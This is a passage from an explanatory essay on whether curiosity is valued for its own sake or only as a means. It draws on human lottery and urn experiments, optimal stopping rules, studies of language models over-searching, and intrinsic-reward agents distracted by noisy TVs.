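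The 44% overstates the case a little, since it includes the free trials. It also counts any accidental choice of paid information as a purchase. A comparison of two models that both allow for random error is more convincing. In one model, people care only about expected winnings. The other subtracts a penalty for prolonged uncertainty, and its size varies from person to person. The second model fitted 37 of the 40 participants better, even after a correction for its extra parameter, while the first predicted too few purchases for every one of them. The second also did better when Bennett and colleagues left out the free trials.

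The experimenters could also address two simpler explanations. Purchases of the news stayed about level over all seven blocks of trials, but they should have dropped off if people were buying it early on to find out how the lotteries worked. The other explanation is that people might have found the random cards so dull that they stopped paying attention. To keep them watching, the experimenters made an occasional card turn up as a white X, and anyone who failed to press a key within a second and a half lost a dollar. Participants caught the X about equally often in both sets, which limits the role of boredom but doesn't exclude it, because a person can watch for an X and still be bored.

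The participants paid to learn the result of the lottery a few seconds sooner. They all saw it at the end of the 18 seconds, whichever cards they had watched. A perfectly patient knowledge-seeking agent would have had no reason to pay, since it would receive the same one bit of information either way.

The natural explanation is that people dislike waiting in uncertainty, but a second experiment complicates it. It had 40 new participants, and the cards turned over every one, three or five seconds, for a total wait of 6, 18 or 30 seconds. People bought the information on 43% of trials, almost the same as before, and slightly more often when the cards turned quickly. If every second of uncertainty were equally unpleasant, they should have bought more often when the cards turned slowly, because the information then spared them more seconds of it. Bennett and colleagues suggest that people discount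 later information as they discount later money. The effect of card speed was small, though, and models with discounting did not fit most participants better.

### Disliking uncertainty or liking information

Does a person who pays for such news want to know, or want to stop not knowing? Bennett and colleagues concede that their data cannot tell. Write $H_0$ for a person's uncertainty before the cards turn over and $H_1$ for the uncertainty that they expect to have afterwards. Someone who dislikes uncertainty suffers a penalty $kH_1$, and someone who likes information enjoys a bonus $k(H_0 - H_1)$. But

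$$-k\,H_1 \;=\; k\,(H_0 - H_1)\;-\;k\,H_0$$

and the last term is the same whichever cards the person watches. The two motives therefore lead to the same choice every time. The authors hope that brain recordings will separate them, since the brain handles pleasant and unpleasant things in different circuits.

Letting people decide whether to hear about a lottery at all might also separate a dislike of uncertainty from a liking for information. The last term is constant only because the experimenter has already raised the question. Someone who merely dislikes uncertainty has no reason to take up a new question and some reason to avoid it, while someone who likes information gains by taking it up and answering it. The difference matters for the convergence claim because a mind that only wanted to be rid of its uncertainty could be content with very little knowledge, as long as nothing reminded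 it of what it didn't know.

### Paying before a decision

Waiting cannot explain all of the demand for useless news. In *Paying for confidence* (Eliaz and Schotter, 2010), students at New York University learned their result as soon as they had made their choice. Each student picked box A or box B, one of which held $20. A computer decided which by choosing one of two urns at random and drawing a ball marked A or B from it. In a typical case, all the balls in one urn were marked A, and so were 60 of the 100 balls in the other. Before picking a box, the student could pay to learn which urn the computer had used.

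Learning which urn was used is worthless for the decision, because A is the better box with either urn. Without this information, A has a 0.8 chance of holding the money. With it, the chance becomes 1 or 0.6, and neither is low enough to justify switching. Students were told in bold in the instructions that A was always the likelier box. Still, 18 of 23 paid 50 cents for the information, and when the second urn held 51 A balls, more than half paid $2, a tenth of the prize.

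Some people may seek facts that cannot change their decision because they have not thought the decision through. Eliaz and Schotter recall an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir, who offered students a cheap holiday if they paid before the results of an important exam came out. Most gave up the discount to wait for the results. Once the results were out, most said they would have gone whether they had passed or failed. The holiday would have been a reward for passing or a consolation for failing, and the students may not have noticed that they would go either way.

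So the experimenters asked a second group of students which box they would pick if they learned that the computer had used the first urn, and which they would pick if it had used the second. They offered the news only after the students had answered. A third group picked a box first and could then buy the news before learning whether they had won.

| Fee, and number of A balls in each urn | Offered the news before choosing | Offered it after stating a choice for each urn | Offered it after choosing a box |
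|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50, 100 and 60 | 78% | 52% | 5% |
| $0.50, 100 and 51 | 74% | 43% | 5% |
| $2.00, 100 and 51 | 57% | 33% | 0% |

In the first case in the table, everyone in the second group who paid had just said that they would pick A with either urn, so a failure to reason through the possible answers cannot be the only reason people paid, though it may well be a large part of the explanation. Eliaz and Schotter stress that the first two groups differed significantly in only one of the fourteen cases they could compare. But with only 23 students in one group and 21 in the other, their test could have missed quite a large effect, and the share who paid fell by a third or more in all three cases shown here.

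The last column is evidence against terminal curiosity. The students knew no more about the urn after choosing a box than before, so anyone who wanted to know about it for its own sake should have been just as willing to pay. Only one student in 21 paid 50 cents. The third group had the same offer as the others, so the result also makes it unlikely that people buy useless information merely because an experimenter offers it.

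Eliaz and Schotter conclude that people want to feel confident at the moment when they decide. In their model, an act with a chance $\theta$ of being right is worth

$$\theta + v(\theta)$$

where $v$ is the value of confidence and rises faster and faster as $\theta$ approaches 1. Take $v(\theta)=\theta^2$. Without the news, the student picks A with a confidence worth $0.8^2 = 0.64$. With the news, the average is $\tfrac12(1^2) + \tfrac12(0.6^2) = 0.68$. The chance of winning is 0.8 in both cases, but the student prefers to have the news. After the choice, confidence no longer counts and the demand disappears. Participants gave explanations of this sort themselves. One wrote that "what I bought was a sense of security, no matter how false".

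Another group of 32 people faced three urns, one good, one middling and one bad, and could pay to ask whether the computer had used a particular urn. When the good urn held only A balls, the bad one held about half A balls and the fee was 50 cents, 18 of the 32 paid. Thirteen of them asked about the bad urn and three about the good one. Someone who wanted as much information as possible would not have favored the bad urn. All three questions give the same number of bits about which urn was used, but asking about the good urn gives about 0.17 bits about where the money is, compared with about 0.11 for the bad urn.

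### Good news and time to plan

People may also want early news because they enjoy looking forward to something good. Economists call this savoring, and it can look exactly like curiosity when there is only one thing to learn. Offering a choice between two pieces of news can separate the motives. Suppose a person will receive the sum of two lottery prizes and may see one of them early. Someone who wants to reduce uncertainty about the total should look at the prize that varies more, whatever its average size, while someone who wants something pleasant to look forward to should look at the prize that is larger on average. Most people respond to both the uncertainty and the average, though the balance differs greatly from person to person, and a minority respond only to the uncertainty. The average amount people will pay to know can therefore reflect several motives.

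Recent work supports the idea that the content of the news matters. In *The Value of Non-Instrumental Information in Anxiety*, Bari and Gershman (2025) asked 227 people to imagine spending an hour locked in a room, with a 1% to 99% chance of winning or losing $1,000 when they came out. Participants said whether they would pay nothing, $5 or $100 to know the outcome at the start of the hour. People generally wanted to know, which replicates an earlier finding by Pierson and Goodman. They were keener when the outcome was a gain and when it was likely. The amount of uncertainty cannot explain the effect of likelihood, because a 10% chance and a 90% chance leave the same uncertainty, 0.47 bits, and an agent that valued information gain would want the news most at 50%.

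Savoring would explain both results, but Bari and Gershman prefer an explanation on which the news is useful after all. Someone who knows that they have won can spend the hour planning what to do with the money, and someone who knows that they haven't can save themselves the effort. Let $p$ be the probability of the outcome, $U$ the benefit of having planned for it, $C$ the effort of planning, $L$ the value of doing no planning at all, and $c$ the cost of the news. For a gain or a loss of fixed size, the news is worth

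$$p\,(U - C) - c \;-\; \max\,(\,pU - C,\; L\,)$$

The first part is the value of finding out and planning only if necessary. The second is the value of planning without finding out or of not planning, whichever is better. With the paper's illustrative values of $U = 1.5$, $C = 0.8$, $L = 0.25$ and $c = 0.1$, the news is worth −0.28 when $p$ is 0.1, 0.14 when $p$ is 0.7, and −0.02 when $p$ is 0.9. The value is negative at 0.1 because an unlikely outcome isn't worth planning for, and at 0.9 because the person may as well start planning for a nearly certain outcome without the news.

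This exposes a weakness of the whole method, which is that an experimenter can make a fact useless within the experiment but not easily in the rest of a participant's life. The explanation works well for $1,000 and an hour but badly for the Melbourne lotteries, because people don't need 18 seconds' notice to plan for 20 cents. The newer study's choices were also imaginary, and Bennett and colleagues warn that people often behave differently when they have to pay real money.

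Bari and Gershman also gave participants questionnaires about anxiety. Those with more bodily symptoms, such as feeling hot in the face, were more willing to pay for the news, which fits the view that some people buy information because they find uncertainty hard to bear. But people who scored high on negative affect, a measure of discontent and low mood, were less willing to pay. In the model, the difference comes from how much each group expects to gain by planning.

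### A habit formed where information usually pays

Outside the laboratory, information is often useful in ways no one could have predicted. Bennett and colleagues suggest that a lasting desire for information could therefore serve people well, even if it costs them a few cents in an artificial lottery. On this view, participants brought to the experiment a habit that they or their ancestors had formed in settings where it was useful.

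The habit explanation fits the urn experiments well. Finding out before you choose is a good rule, because finding out afterwards is usually a waste of effort, and the results in the table match that rule. The explanation also fits the students' interest in the bad urn, which came closest of the three to changing the decision because its second box was almost as good as the first. Eliaz and Schotter take the students' questions as evidence for a love of confidence, but a rough sense of which facts tend to matter would have produced the same questions.

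Habits should weaken when they stop being useful, but this one shows little sign of weakening. Eliaz and Schotter gave 24 people the same urn problem twenty times. Half never bought the information, and the rest bought it in about two-thirds of their rounds, with 40 purchases in the first five rounds and 34 in the last five. The Melbourne participants were just as steady. But an hour in a laboratory is short compared with a lifetime in which asking was useful, so these results are much stronger evidence against temporary confusion as the explanation than against habit.

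*If it's important, then I'm curious* (Dubey, Griffiths and Lombrozo, 2022) gives evidence that curiosity follows usefulness. The researchers first had about 300 people rate questions from a popular internet forum for simple explanations. People were more curious about a question if they thought the answer would benefit them or society, even when the researchers allowed for how confident people were that they already knew the answer.

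The researchers then tested whether usefulness causes curiosity by giving 240 people short articles about the biology of fruit flies and rats. Each person read that one animal was valuable to medical research and that the other's value was doubtful. Curiosity about the animal presented as useful rose by 1.04 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.44 for the other. When participants could uncover five of eight hidden facts, they chose about three on the animal presented as useful and two on the other.

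In a third experiment, people read about the medical uses of fruit flies, their role in the environment, or interesting details of how they reproduce. The medical article raised curiosity most. The details about reproduction did not significantly raise it, although readers felt they understood the subject better afterwards.

None of these readers could do anything with a fact about fruit flies, yet their curiosity still responded to signs of usefulness. Dubey and colleagues use this to challenge the common definition of curiosity as a desire for information with no practical use, though they accept that people usually experience it as a desire to know for its own sake. Both can be true if a mind learns, or inherits, a liking for the kinds of knowledge that tend to help. The experiment is limited as evidence about final goals because participants didn't have to give anything up to learn a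 fact. It shows which facts they preferred, but not what they would have given up to learn them.

One version of the convergence claim holds that minds that compete end up wanting knowledge that raises their general ability. The Melbourne participants are a poor example of this, since learning the result of a 20-cent lottery makes nobody more capable. They look more like Ngo's trained system, which keeps pursuing a kind of inquiry after it has stopped bringing rewards.

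### What paying and refusing rule out

A person who pays real money for a fact, understanding that it cannot affect any of their choices, wants something besides money and is not treating knowledge only as a means to it. The Melbourne results show this for most participants. They do not establish terminal curiosity, because people also want relief, savoring and confidence, and news can be a means to each.

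Each of these other motives should appear only under certain conditions, though. Someone who seeks relief needs a question that is already bothering them. Someone who savors should lose interest when the news is likely to be bad, and someone who wants confidence should lose interest once they have made the decision. Terminal curiosity should persist even when none of these motives applies. The students who had already picked a box were close to that situation, since they had no decision left to make and almost no time to wait, and nearly all of them kept their 50 cents. In a follow-up that Eliaz and Schotter describe, very few people would pay to learn which urn it was once they knew what they had won.

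Refusing to pay sets an upper limit on how much a person values that particular fact. A student who declined would soon find out whether box A held the money, which gives a hint about the urn, but would never resolve the remaining 0.76 bits or so of uncertainty about the urn. Declining to pay 50 cents for that information implies that the student's weight on information, the $\beta$ of the mixed agent, is less than about 65 cents per bit. But few people value all information equally. A student with no interest in an imaginary urn might happily pay to learn how copper gets into a hillside, so a refusal is weak evidence about curiosity in general unless the student also refuses very low prices on many subjects.

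A more informative test would change how useful a fact is while keeping the fact itself the same. Artemov and Pan (2026), in *Priority Transparency, Admission Chances, and Information Acquisition in School Choice*, use a laboratory market that lends itself to this. A student admitted to school A receives 30 Australian dollars. School B has room for everyone and pays either 40 or 10, with equal probability, and the student can pay to learn which. Suppose that the student cares only about average earnings and has a chance $q$ of getting into A if they ask for it. Without the news they ask for A and expect $30q + 25(1-q) = 25 + 5q$. With it, they take B if it pays 40 and ask for A otherwise, and expect

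$$\tfrac12(40) + \tfrac12\big(30q + 10(1-q)\big) = 25 + 10q$$

The news is therefore worth $5q$, which falls to zero as the chance of admission does. Any amount a student would still pay when $q$ is zero measures curiosity, or something else that could explain the payment.

Payments at $q = 0$ could also measure error. Artemov and Pan find that participants do not respond to their admission chances as they should, even when the experimenters tell them those chances. Anyone who pays at $q = 0$ may not have realized that they had no chance of getting into school A, so the experimenter would have to ask them, as Eliaz and Schotter did, what they would do with each answer.

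## Stopping when information costs more than it is worth

The next piece of information would usually help a little, so an agent has to decide whether it would help enough to be worth getting. If the agent wants knowledge only as a means, it should keep inquiring while the expected gain outweighs the time and resources it would take, and then stop, however much it still doesn't know. The expected gain has to include the value of any further inquiries that the next one would make worthwhile.

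That last requirement means the agent must reason backward from its final chance to learn. Write $p$ for its present belief, $V_0(p)$ for the value of the best act given that belief, and $c$ for the price of a test. With $n$ tests still available, its position is worth

$$V_n(p) = \max\Big\{\,V_0(p),\;\; \mathbb{E}\big[V_{n-1}(p')\big] - c\,\Big\}$$

where $p'$ is its belief after the next test. The first option is to act now. The second is to pay for a test and carry on with one test fewer. The *stopping rule* is to act as soon as the first option is at least as good as the second.

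After one negative result, the prospector's second test was worth nothing on its own but about $2,900 if a free third test could follow. If each remaining test costs $1,000, the third test would be worth $10,000 after a positive second result, or $9,000 after subtracting its price. The second test has a 2/7 chance (about 29%) of coming back positive, so it is worth 2/7 × $9,000, or about $2,570. That is more than its $1,000 price, so she should still buy it. If it comes back negative, she should sell without buying the third, because even a positive result would not change her decision.

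An observer who overlooked the third test would attribute this purchase to a love of geology worth at least $7,000 per bit of information. To learn anything from when an agent stops gathering information, he has to know its *horizon*, which is how many more chances it expects to get to learn things and use them.

### Two prospectors who stop at the same point

An agent with terminal curiosity also stops investigating, either because little is left to learn or because learning more would mean giving up something it values more. Suppose there are unlimited laboratories, each charging $1,000 for a test. If the prospector cares only about money, her best rule is to sell once negative results outnumber positive ones by two and to mine once positive results outnumber negative ones by three. She will buy 3.7 tests on average and will be left with 0.24 bits of uncertainty if she sells and 0.16 bits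 if she mines.

Her sister has no interest in the mine but would pay $10,000 for each bit of information about the hill. When negative results lead by two, the next test would give her only 0.045 bits on average, worth about $450. That is less than the test costs, and the later tests it might lead to don't make up the difference, so she stops. She also stops when positive results lead by three. Given the same results, the two sisters buy the same tests.

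An experimenter could separate them by changing what the mine is worth:

| Circumstances | Wants only money | Wants only knowledge, at $10,000 a bit |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs as before | Stops when negatives lead by two or positives by three | Stops at the same points |
| All payoffs ten times as large | Stops when negatives lead by four or positives by five | No change |
| The option has already been sold | Buys no tests | No change |

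### The last choice

Experimenters can also vary the horizon. In 2014 Wilson, Geana and colleagues published the *horizon task*, in which people choose between two slot machines. Each machine gives between 1 and 100 points per play, varying around a fixed average that is higher for one machine than for the other. The experimenters dictate the first four plays of every game. In half the games the player must play one machine three times and the other once, so the machine played once is more informative to play next. After the four dictated plays, the player has either one free choice or six, and knows which from the start of the game.

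A player who tries the lesser-known machine with six choices left and finds it better can use it five more times. If only one choice is left, the discovery is useless because the next game brings new machines. *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* therefore treats the single-choice games as a baseline for each person's general attitude to the unknown.

The researchers look only at the first free choice and estimate an *information bonus*, the number of points by which a player seems to overrate the lesser-known machine. With $h$ choices left, the bonus might have three parts:

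$$A_h = P_h + K + R$$

$P_h$ is what the information is worth for later choices, $K$ is any liking for information itself, and $R$ is any liking for risk, which is negative for a cautious player. On the last choice, $P_1$ is zero. A risk-neutral player with purely instrumental curiosity would have no bonus at all, while a terminally curious one would still give up some expected reward to see what the machine does. Exploration that disappears on the last choice therefore indicates instrumental curiosity.

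Wilson and colleagues tested 31 students in 320 games each. For 25 of the 30 people they analyzed, the bonus was larger with six choices left than with one. In the long games, players chose the lesser-known machine half the time even when its average so far was 8 points lower. Their bonus was somewhat larger than an ideal player's, which could come from a little terminal curiosity or from a rough guess at what the information was worth.

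The single-choice games suggest that $K$ is small. *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* (Sadeghiyeh, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports on 82 students who played the task. They chose the more informative machine 51.5% of the time with one choice left and 54.9% with six. The increase was not statistically significant, but it is consistent with the original result. The 51.5% is close to the 50% expected from players with no preference, which suggests that the students placed little value on learning about the machines for its own sake, unless a dislike of risk offset it.

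Attitudes to risk affect people's choices in these games. When Wilson's group had people play to avoid losing points, the players chose the lesser-known machine more often in both the single-choice and the long games, by about the same amount. Sadeghiyeh and colleagues expected people who care little about delayed rewards to explore less, and by the usual measure they did. But the difference came from the single-choice games, where the impatient students chose the lesser-known machine more often, and not from the long games, where the information was useful.

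The effect of the horizon is reliable in groups. Witte, Thalmann and Schulz (2025), in *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality*, found it in 236 people and again six weeks later in the 175 who returned. But the consistency of people's scores between the two sessions was only 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the scores barely correlated with information seeking in two other games. A researcher could therefore use the task to study people in general, but not to identify which individuals are curious. Rats also sought information in a version of the task built for them, but the horizon affected them in the opposite direction, which planning for later choices cannot explain.

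Even in people, planning may not explain all of the effect. In *Individual differences in strategic exploration may reflect rational consideration of learning*, Nussenbaum and Daw (2024) had 163 adults pick apples from two trees, with either one or four free choices per game. In some blocks, participants also saw the apple from the tree they didn't choose, so they would learn the same things whichever tree they picked. Wanting information, whether as a means or as an end, therefore gave them no reason to prefer the lesser-known tree. They still chose it more often in games with four free choices than in games with one.

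One explanation is that they learned less from apples they hadn't picked. On average, those apples influenced later choices about 77% as much as the ones they had picked, and the people who learned best from them also adjusted their exploring most. That would make the behavior instrumental after all, if people know that they learn less from apples they don't pick. But Nussenbaum and Daw also allow that people may take more risks when they have many choices left, or may follow a simple rule of exploring in long games. In either case, part of the change between horizons would be unrelated to the value of information.

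An information bonus can also appear in a system that nobody designed to seek information. Flimm, Tuzsus and colleagues (2025), in *Recurrent Neural Network Exploration Strategies During Reinforcement Learning Depend on Network Capacity*, trained 180 small neural networks on a game with four slot machines whose payoffs drift over 300 plays. The networks received reward for points and nothing for exploring. The researchers then described each network's choices with the kind of formula they use for people. The bonus grew with the size of the network, but adding it to the formula clearly improved the description only for the largest networks. A bonus in the formula is thus compatible with training on reward alone. Learning more about the motive would require checking whether the bonus fades as the last play approaches.

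### Effort as a price

People might have little interest in slot machines but still be curious about other things. In *Curiosity overpowers cognitive effort avoidance tendencies*, Spitzer, Strittmatter and colleagues (2025) made people work for trivia answers, which have no obvious use. In each of three experiments, about 60 people rated their curiosity about 20 questions. To see an answer, they then had to watch swarms of dots, most of them moving at random, and judge whether the rest were drifting up or down.

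In the first experiment, participants could skip a question or see its answer by doing between 6 and 14 of these judgments and getting at least 70% correct. They skipped 61% of the answers. A rise of one standard deviation in curiosity about a question roughly tripled the odds that they would try for the answer. An agent with a limited liking for knowledge should behave this way, working for the answers it wants most and skipping the rest.

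Skipping also saved time in the first experiment, so in the second, everyone made six judgments that took equally long whether they were easy or hard. Participants could choose easy judgments and not see the answer, or hard ones that revealed it. They chose the hard ones about half the time, and curiosity affected their choice even more than in the first experiment. They were less willing to choose hard judgments after scoring below 70% on their previous attempt. This is consistent with weighing their chance of getting the answer, but they may simply have disliked making mistakes.

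In the third experiment, the answer appeared whichever task participants chose, and curiosity then had no effect on the choice. This suggests that curious participants in the second experiment were working for the answer and weren't just keener on hard work. But participants in the third experiment picked the easy task only 58% of the time, which was not significantly more than half. Some people apparently don't mind looking closely at dots, so choosing the hard task was little sacrifice for them.

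Deciding what to explore takes effort, which an observer can easily overlook. In *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty*, 194 people turned over cards at four tables to learn which of the two decks on each table held more of a given color. They earned nothing until a test at the end. Given a choice of two tables, they usually chose the one they knew less about. On about a fifth of the trials, when they knew very little about either, they chose the more familiar one. They decided faster that way and learned no less. An observer who measured only the available information would have seen this as a failure of curiosity, when they may have been saving mental effort.

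### A million years of cheesecake

With a long enough time horizon, purely instrumental curiosity could last longer than human history. In *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine a superintelligence that controls a billion galaxies and wants only to eat tasty cheesecake. It can't work out the best recipe in advance, so it spends its first million years, and one galaxy, trying every plausible kind without repeating any. Along the way it investigates any technology that might help. When the expected improvement from trying another recipe becomes negligible, it switches all at once to the best one it has found and eats that until the end of time.

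The agent is following the prospector's stopping rule with much larger numbers. It uses up one galaxy on research because the results can improve the cheesecake in all the others, so a visitor in the year 500,000 would find a civilization apparently devoted to research. The agent will stop once research can no longer improve the cheesecake. An agent that also loved discovery would go on experimenting past that point, at least a little.

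Yudkowsky and Soares call this a simplified case and don't expect real superintelligences to be obsessed with cheesecake. The clean switch depends on their assumptions that the agent's tastes stay fixed and that it never gets bored, and also on the world holding no more surprises. If recipes could get worse or rivals could appear, the agent would have to keep checking, just as someone playing slot machines should if the payoffs drift. So an agent may keep inquiring only because its world keeps changing.

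The same essay points out that instrumental curiosity need not be narrow. People sometimes dig up a patch of ground for no reason and find something valuable. A mind with no urge to dig could notice this and set aside time for small investigations with no obvious purpose. An observer would need to know how often it expected these to turn up something valuable before concluding that it had gone on too long.

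### When language models search too long

Language models that can search the web or run tests also have to decide when to stop, and they often go on too long. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, gave nine models 1,188 questions, half of which had no proper answer, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. With search, the models correctly answered 68.8% of the answerable questions, up from 55.5%, but they rightly declined to answer only 47.7% of the unanswerable ones, down from 54.7%. Search also doubled the computation used for each correct response.

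The researchers also varied the number of searches allowed for o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025. Its accuracy on answerable questions jumped with the first search and leveled off at around seven searches. The cost kept rising up to the limit of 19, while the model got steadily worse at recognizing questions it should not answer.

A desire to know is a poor explanation for this persistent searching. No amount of searching will reveal who wins a tournament that hasn't taken place, and an agent that wanted knowledge would do better to look up something else. Xie and colleagues point to training that rewards only the final result. If training doesn't penalize searching, a model has no reason to learn when to stop. By Good's theorem, an agent that handles evidence well should accept all free information. These models handle evidence less well, since irrelevant pages can lead them to answer when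 they should have declined.

A model may also go wrong because it lacks a good estimate of its own uncertainty. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) tested this with a game in which one of three boxes holds a prize. The model can open a box to claim the prize or first check whether a box holds it, but each check shrinks the prize by a known factor. With two boxes left and a 70% chance that the prize is in the first, a check is worthwhile if it leaves more than 70% of the prize.

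Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, matched the researchers' benchmark for optimal play in 23% of games when they didn't tell it the odds for each box, and in 94% when they did. The low score is expected, since nobody could play well without the odds. The high score is more informative. It shows that the model could stop at the right point once it had the odds, and that it had no strong urge to keep checking.

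Outside such games, the model has to estimate the numbers itself. Ding and colleagues gave it 1,000 factual questions and let it search before answering. As before, searching reduced its reward. A search gave it the right answer about 58% of the time, so if searching halved the reward, it should have searched only when its chance of being right without searching was below about 29%. With its step-by-step reasoning switched off, it searched on 98% of the questions, almost regardless of how much searching reduced the reward. With reasoning on, it searched on 61% but still responded only weakly to the size of the reduction.

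The model's stated confidence was a very bad guide to whether it was right, with an average error of 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. A simple statistical correction reduced the error to 0.03. When the researchers gave the model the corrected figures, it searched slightly more often overall, for 65% of the questions, but it searched more when the penalty for searching was small and less when it was large, and it earned more reward. A model that had been seeking information for its own sake would not have needed better confidence estimates to search at the right times.

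Training with a penalty for gathering information doesn't necessarily fix the problem. In another task, the model had to load a data file whose format it didn't know. It could test its guesses about the format first or run its code and see if it worked. Even after reinforcement learning in which both actions reduced the reward, the model always tested first, including when running the code would have reduced the reward less. When Ding and colleagues added estimates of the likely format, the model began to vary its approach with the size of the penalties.

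Unlike a desire, a fixed routine like this doesn't respond to how much must be given up for the information. Spitzer's participants worked for the answers they most wanted and skipped the others, and the buyers of early lottery news in Melbourne bought less of it as its price rose. A model that always tests first, however much it must give up, doesn't seem to be weighing knowledge against anything. Better evidence of terminal curiosity would be a model that knows the true odds and considers what it gives up by searching, but still does some extra searching, and does less of it when it must give up more. The box game comes close to those conditions and produced very little extra searching, though the location of a prize is not very interesting.

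## Indifference to unpredictable noise

An event can be surprising without teaching anything. If you know that a coin is fair, each flip surprises you by $-\log_2 \tfrac12 = 1$ bit, and after a million flips you know no more about the next one than you did at the start. Now suppose you know nothing about the coin, so that every bias from always tails to always heads seems equally likely. The first flip is just as surprising, but it also tells you something about the coin. Write $\theta$ for the coin's chance of landing heads. The information gain is your uncertainty about the flip, minus the uncertainty that would remain if you already knew $\theta$:

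$$H(\tfrac12) - \int_0^1 H(\theta)\,d\theta \;\approx\; 1 - 0.72 \;=\; 0.28 \text{ bits}$$

On average, you learn about 0.20 bits about the coin's bias from the second flip, 0.06 from the tenth and 0.007 from the hundredth. By then you know the bias quite well, but if the coin is close to fair, each flip still surprises you by almost a full bit.

Researchers call uncertainty *epistemic* if observation can reduce it and *aleatoric* if it can't. Noise produces the aleatoric kind. Agents with purely instrumental curiosity and agents with purely terminal curiosity both ignore noise, the first because observing it can't improve any choice and the second because it brings no knowledge. Anyone who pays to watch flips of a coin they know is fair must want something else, such as excitement.

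The agent has to know that it is watching noise, though. The output of a computer's random-number generator looks like noise to anyone who can't work out the rule behind it, and a run of real coin flips can seem to follow a rule.

### Four internal rewards and a television

A program that learns by trial and error may go a long time without reward. In a maze, for example, it may receive none until it finds the exit. Engineers therefore often add an internal reward for exploring. A standard test of such rewards is the *noisy TV*, a screen in the program's world that shows random images. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) distinguish screens that are always on from screens that the program turns on by its own action.

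In the table, $\hat s_{t+1}$ is the agent's prediction of the next situation $s_{t+1}$, $N(s)$ is how many times it has met situation $s$, and $w$ is the set of weights it gives its hypotheses. The agent's errors on the same event before and after it learns from that event are $e_t$ and $e_{t+1}$.

| Internal reward | Typical formula | Response to the noisy TV |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | $\lVert \hat s_{t+1} - s_{t+1} \rVert$ | Keeps watching, because the errors never go away |
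| Novelty bonus | $1/\sqrt{N(s)+1}$ | Keeps watching while the images are new or rare |
| Information gain | $\mathrm{Ent}(w) - \mathrm{Ent}(w \mid s_{t+1})$ | Stops once it has learned how the screen behaves |
| Learning progress | $e_t - e_{t+1}$ | Stops once its predictions no longer improve |

Suppose the screen shows one of 50 images at random. Each image always surprises the agent by $\log_2 50 \approx 5.6$ bits, while the novelty bonus slowly declines. After 1,000 looks, the agent has seen each image about 20 times and still receives a bonus of about 0.22, whereas a blank wall would bring only 0.03 after as many looks. If the screen shows random dots instead, images almost never repeat, and the bonus stays at its maximum.

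Novelty and surprise often occur together, but they differ. *Novelty is not surprise* (Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a fridge sent away for repair. If you knew it would be gone, the kitchen looks novel without it but doesn't surprise you.

Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, pointed out that his earlier design, which rewarded a program whenever its predictions failed, would fixate on whatever was inherently unpredictable. He proposed rewarding improvement in the predictions instead. In a partly random world with 100 states, the new program's errors fell up to ten times faster than those of a program that explored at random, because it concentrated on the places where its predictions could still improve.

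Yuri Burda and colleagues made the problem famous with *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018). They rewarded an agent for prediction error and put it in a virtual maze with a television. The agent learned the maze much more slowly when it could flip through random channels.

The same year, *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) introduced a way to measure novelty without counting. A fixed neural network $f$ with random weights turns each observation $x$ into a list of numbers, and a second network $\hat f$ is trained to predict those numbers on observations the agent has seen. The reward is the prediction error, $\lVert \hat f(x) - f(x)\rVert^2$, which tends to be large for unfamiliar observations. Since $f$ always gives the same output for the same image, the second network can learn to predict the output for any image it sees often enough, but a screen that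 never repeats an image can still keep producing reward.

### Wanting surprise and wanting knowledge

The software that Aslanides built to compare idealized agents includes a demonstration called "Hooked on noise", in which one square of a maze produces random observations and no reward. It compares the knowledge-seeking agent with two agents that seek entropy, meaning that they prefer observations they consider unlikely. One entropy seeker has the utility $-\log \xi(e)$ and the other $-\xi(e)$, where $\xi(e)$ is the probability the agent gave to observation $e$. Aslanides reports that both entropy seekers got stuck on the noise and failed to explore, while the knowledge-seeking agent explored normally.

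The entropy seekers would do well in a world without chance. Every hypothesis would predict each observation with certainty, so an observation could seem unlikely only if the agent didn't know which hypothesis was right, and seeing it would rule some of them out. If the world includes chance, an observation can also seem unlikely because all the hypotheses give it the same low probability. The entropy seekers' utilities depend only on $\xi$, which is the same in both cases, so unlike the knowledge-seeking agent, they cannot tell noise from ignorance.

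*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes an imaginary machine that makes an agent choose between stimulation and knowledge. The machine has a display and an alarm that may ring once, after an unknown delay, or never. When the agent starts the machine, it must choose one of two permanent settings. The first reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then turns the display off. The second leaves that question unanswered but keeps the display on, showing random digits and colors that respond to the agent's buttons. The agent already knows the odds that govern the display, so it can learn nothing from watching it.

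The paper works out what an agent would do if it maximized each reward perfectly. With either of Aslanides's entropy-seeking utilities, the agent chooses the display. It does the same with a count-based novelty bonus if it adds up its rewards over at least 64 steps. With information gain, it chooses the answer if it values earlier gains at least slightly more than later ones. If it does not, and it can wait forever, the settings tie at 2 bits each, because an agent that listens long enough becomes almost certain whether the alarm will ring.

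A reward for changes in belief can also go wrong if it measures them badly. Suppose there are 16 equally likely possibilities, or four unknown bits. One option reveals all four bits at once, and another reveals only three, one at a time. Viteri and colleagues consider a reward that adds up how far each probability moves. Learning everything at once moves one probability from 1/16 to 1 and the other fifteen from 1/16 to 0, for a total of 1.875. Learning a single bit doubles half of the remaining probabilities and reduces the others to zero, which adds 1 each time, for a total of 3. The agent therefore prefers the option that teaches it less, because its beliefs change more in total by this measure. Information gain is higher for the first option, at 4 bits compared with 3.

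### Separating noise from ignorance in practice

The knowledge-seeking agent can calculate exactly what it should expect to learn from each action. Ordinary programs have to estimate how much of their error they could remove by learning, and they can easily get this wrong.

Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, tested several rewards in a grid of 900 squares. Each square in one half of the grid showed the agent a fixed pattern of 200 black or white dots. Squares in the other half showed new random dots at every visit. The researchers measured each agent's average error on the learnable half after 35,000 steps. An agent that knew nothing and guessed halfway between black and white for every dot would have an error of about 7.07.

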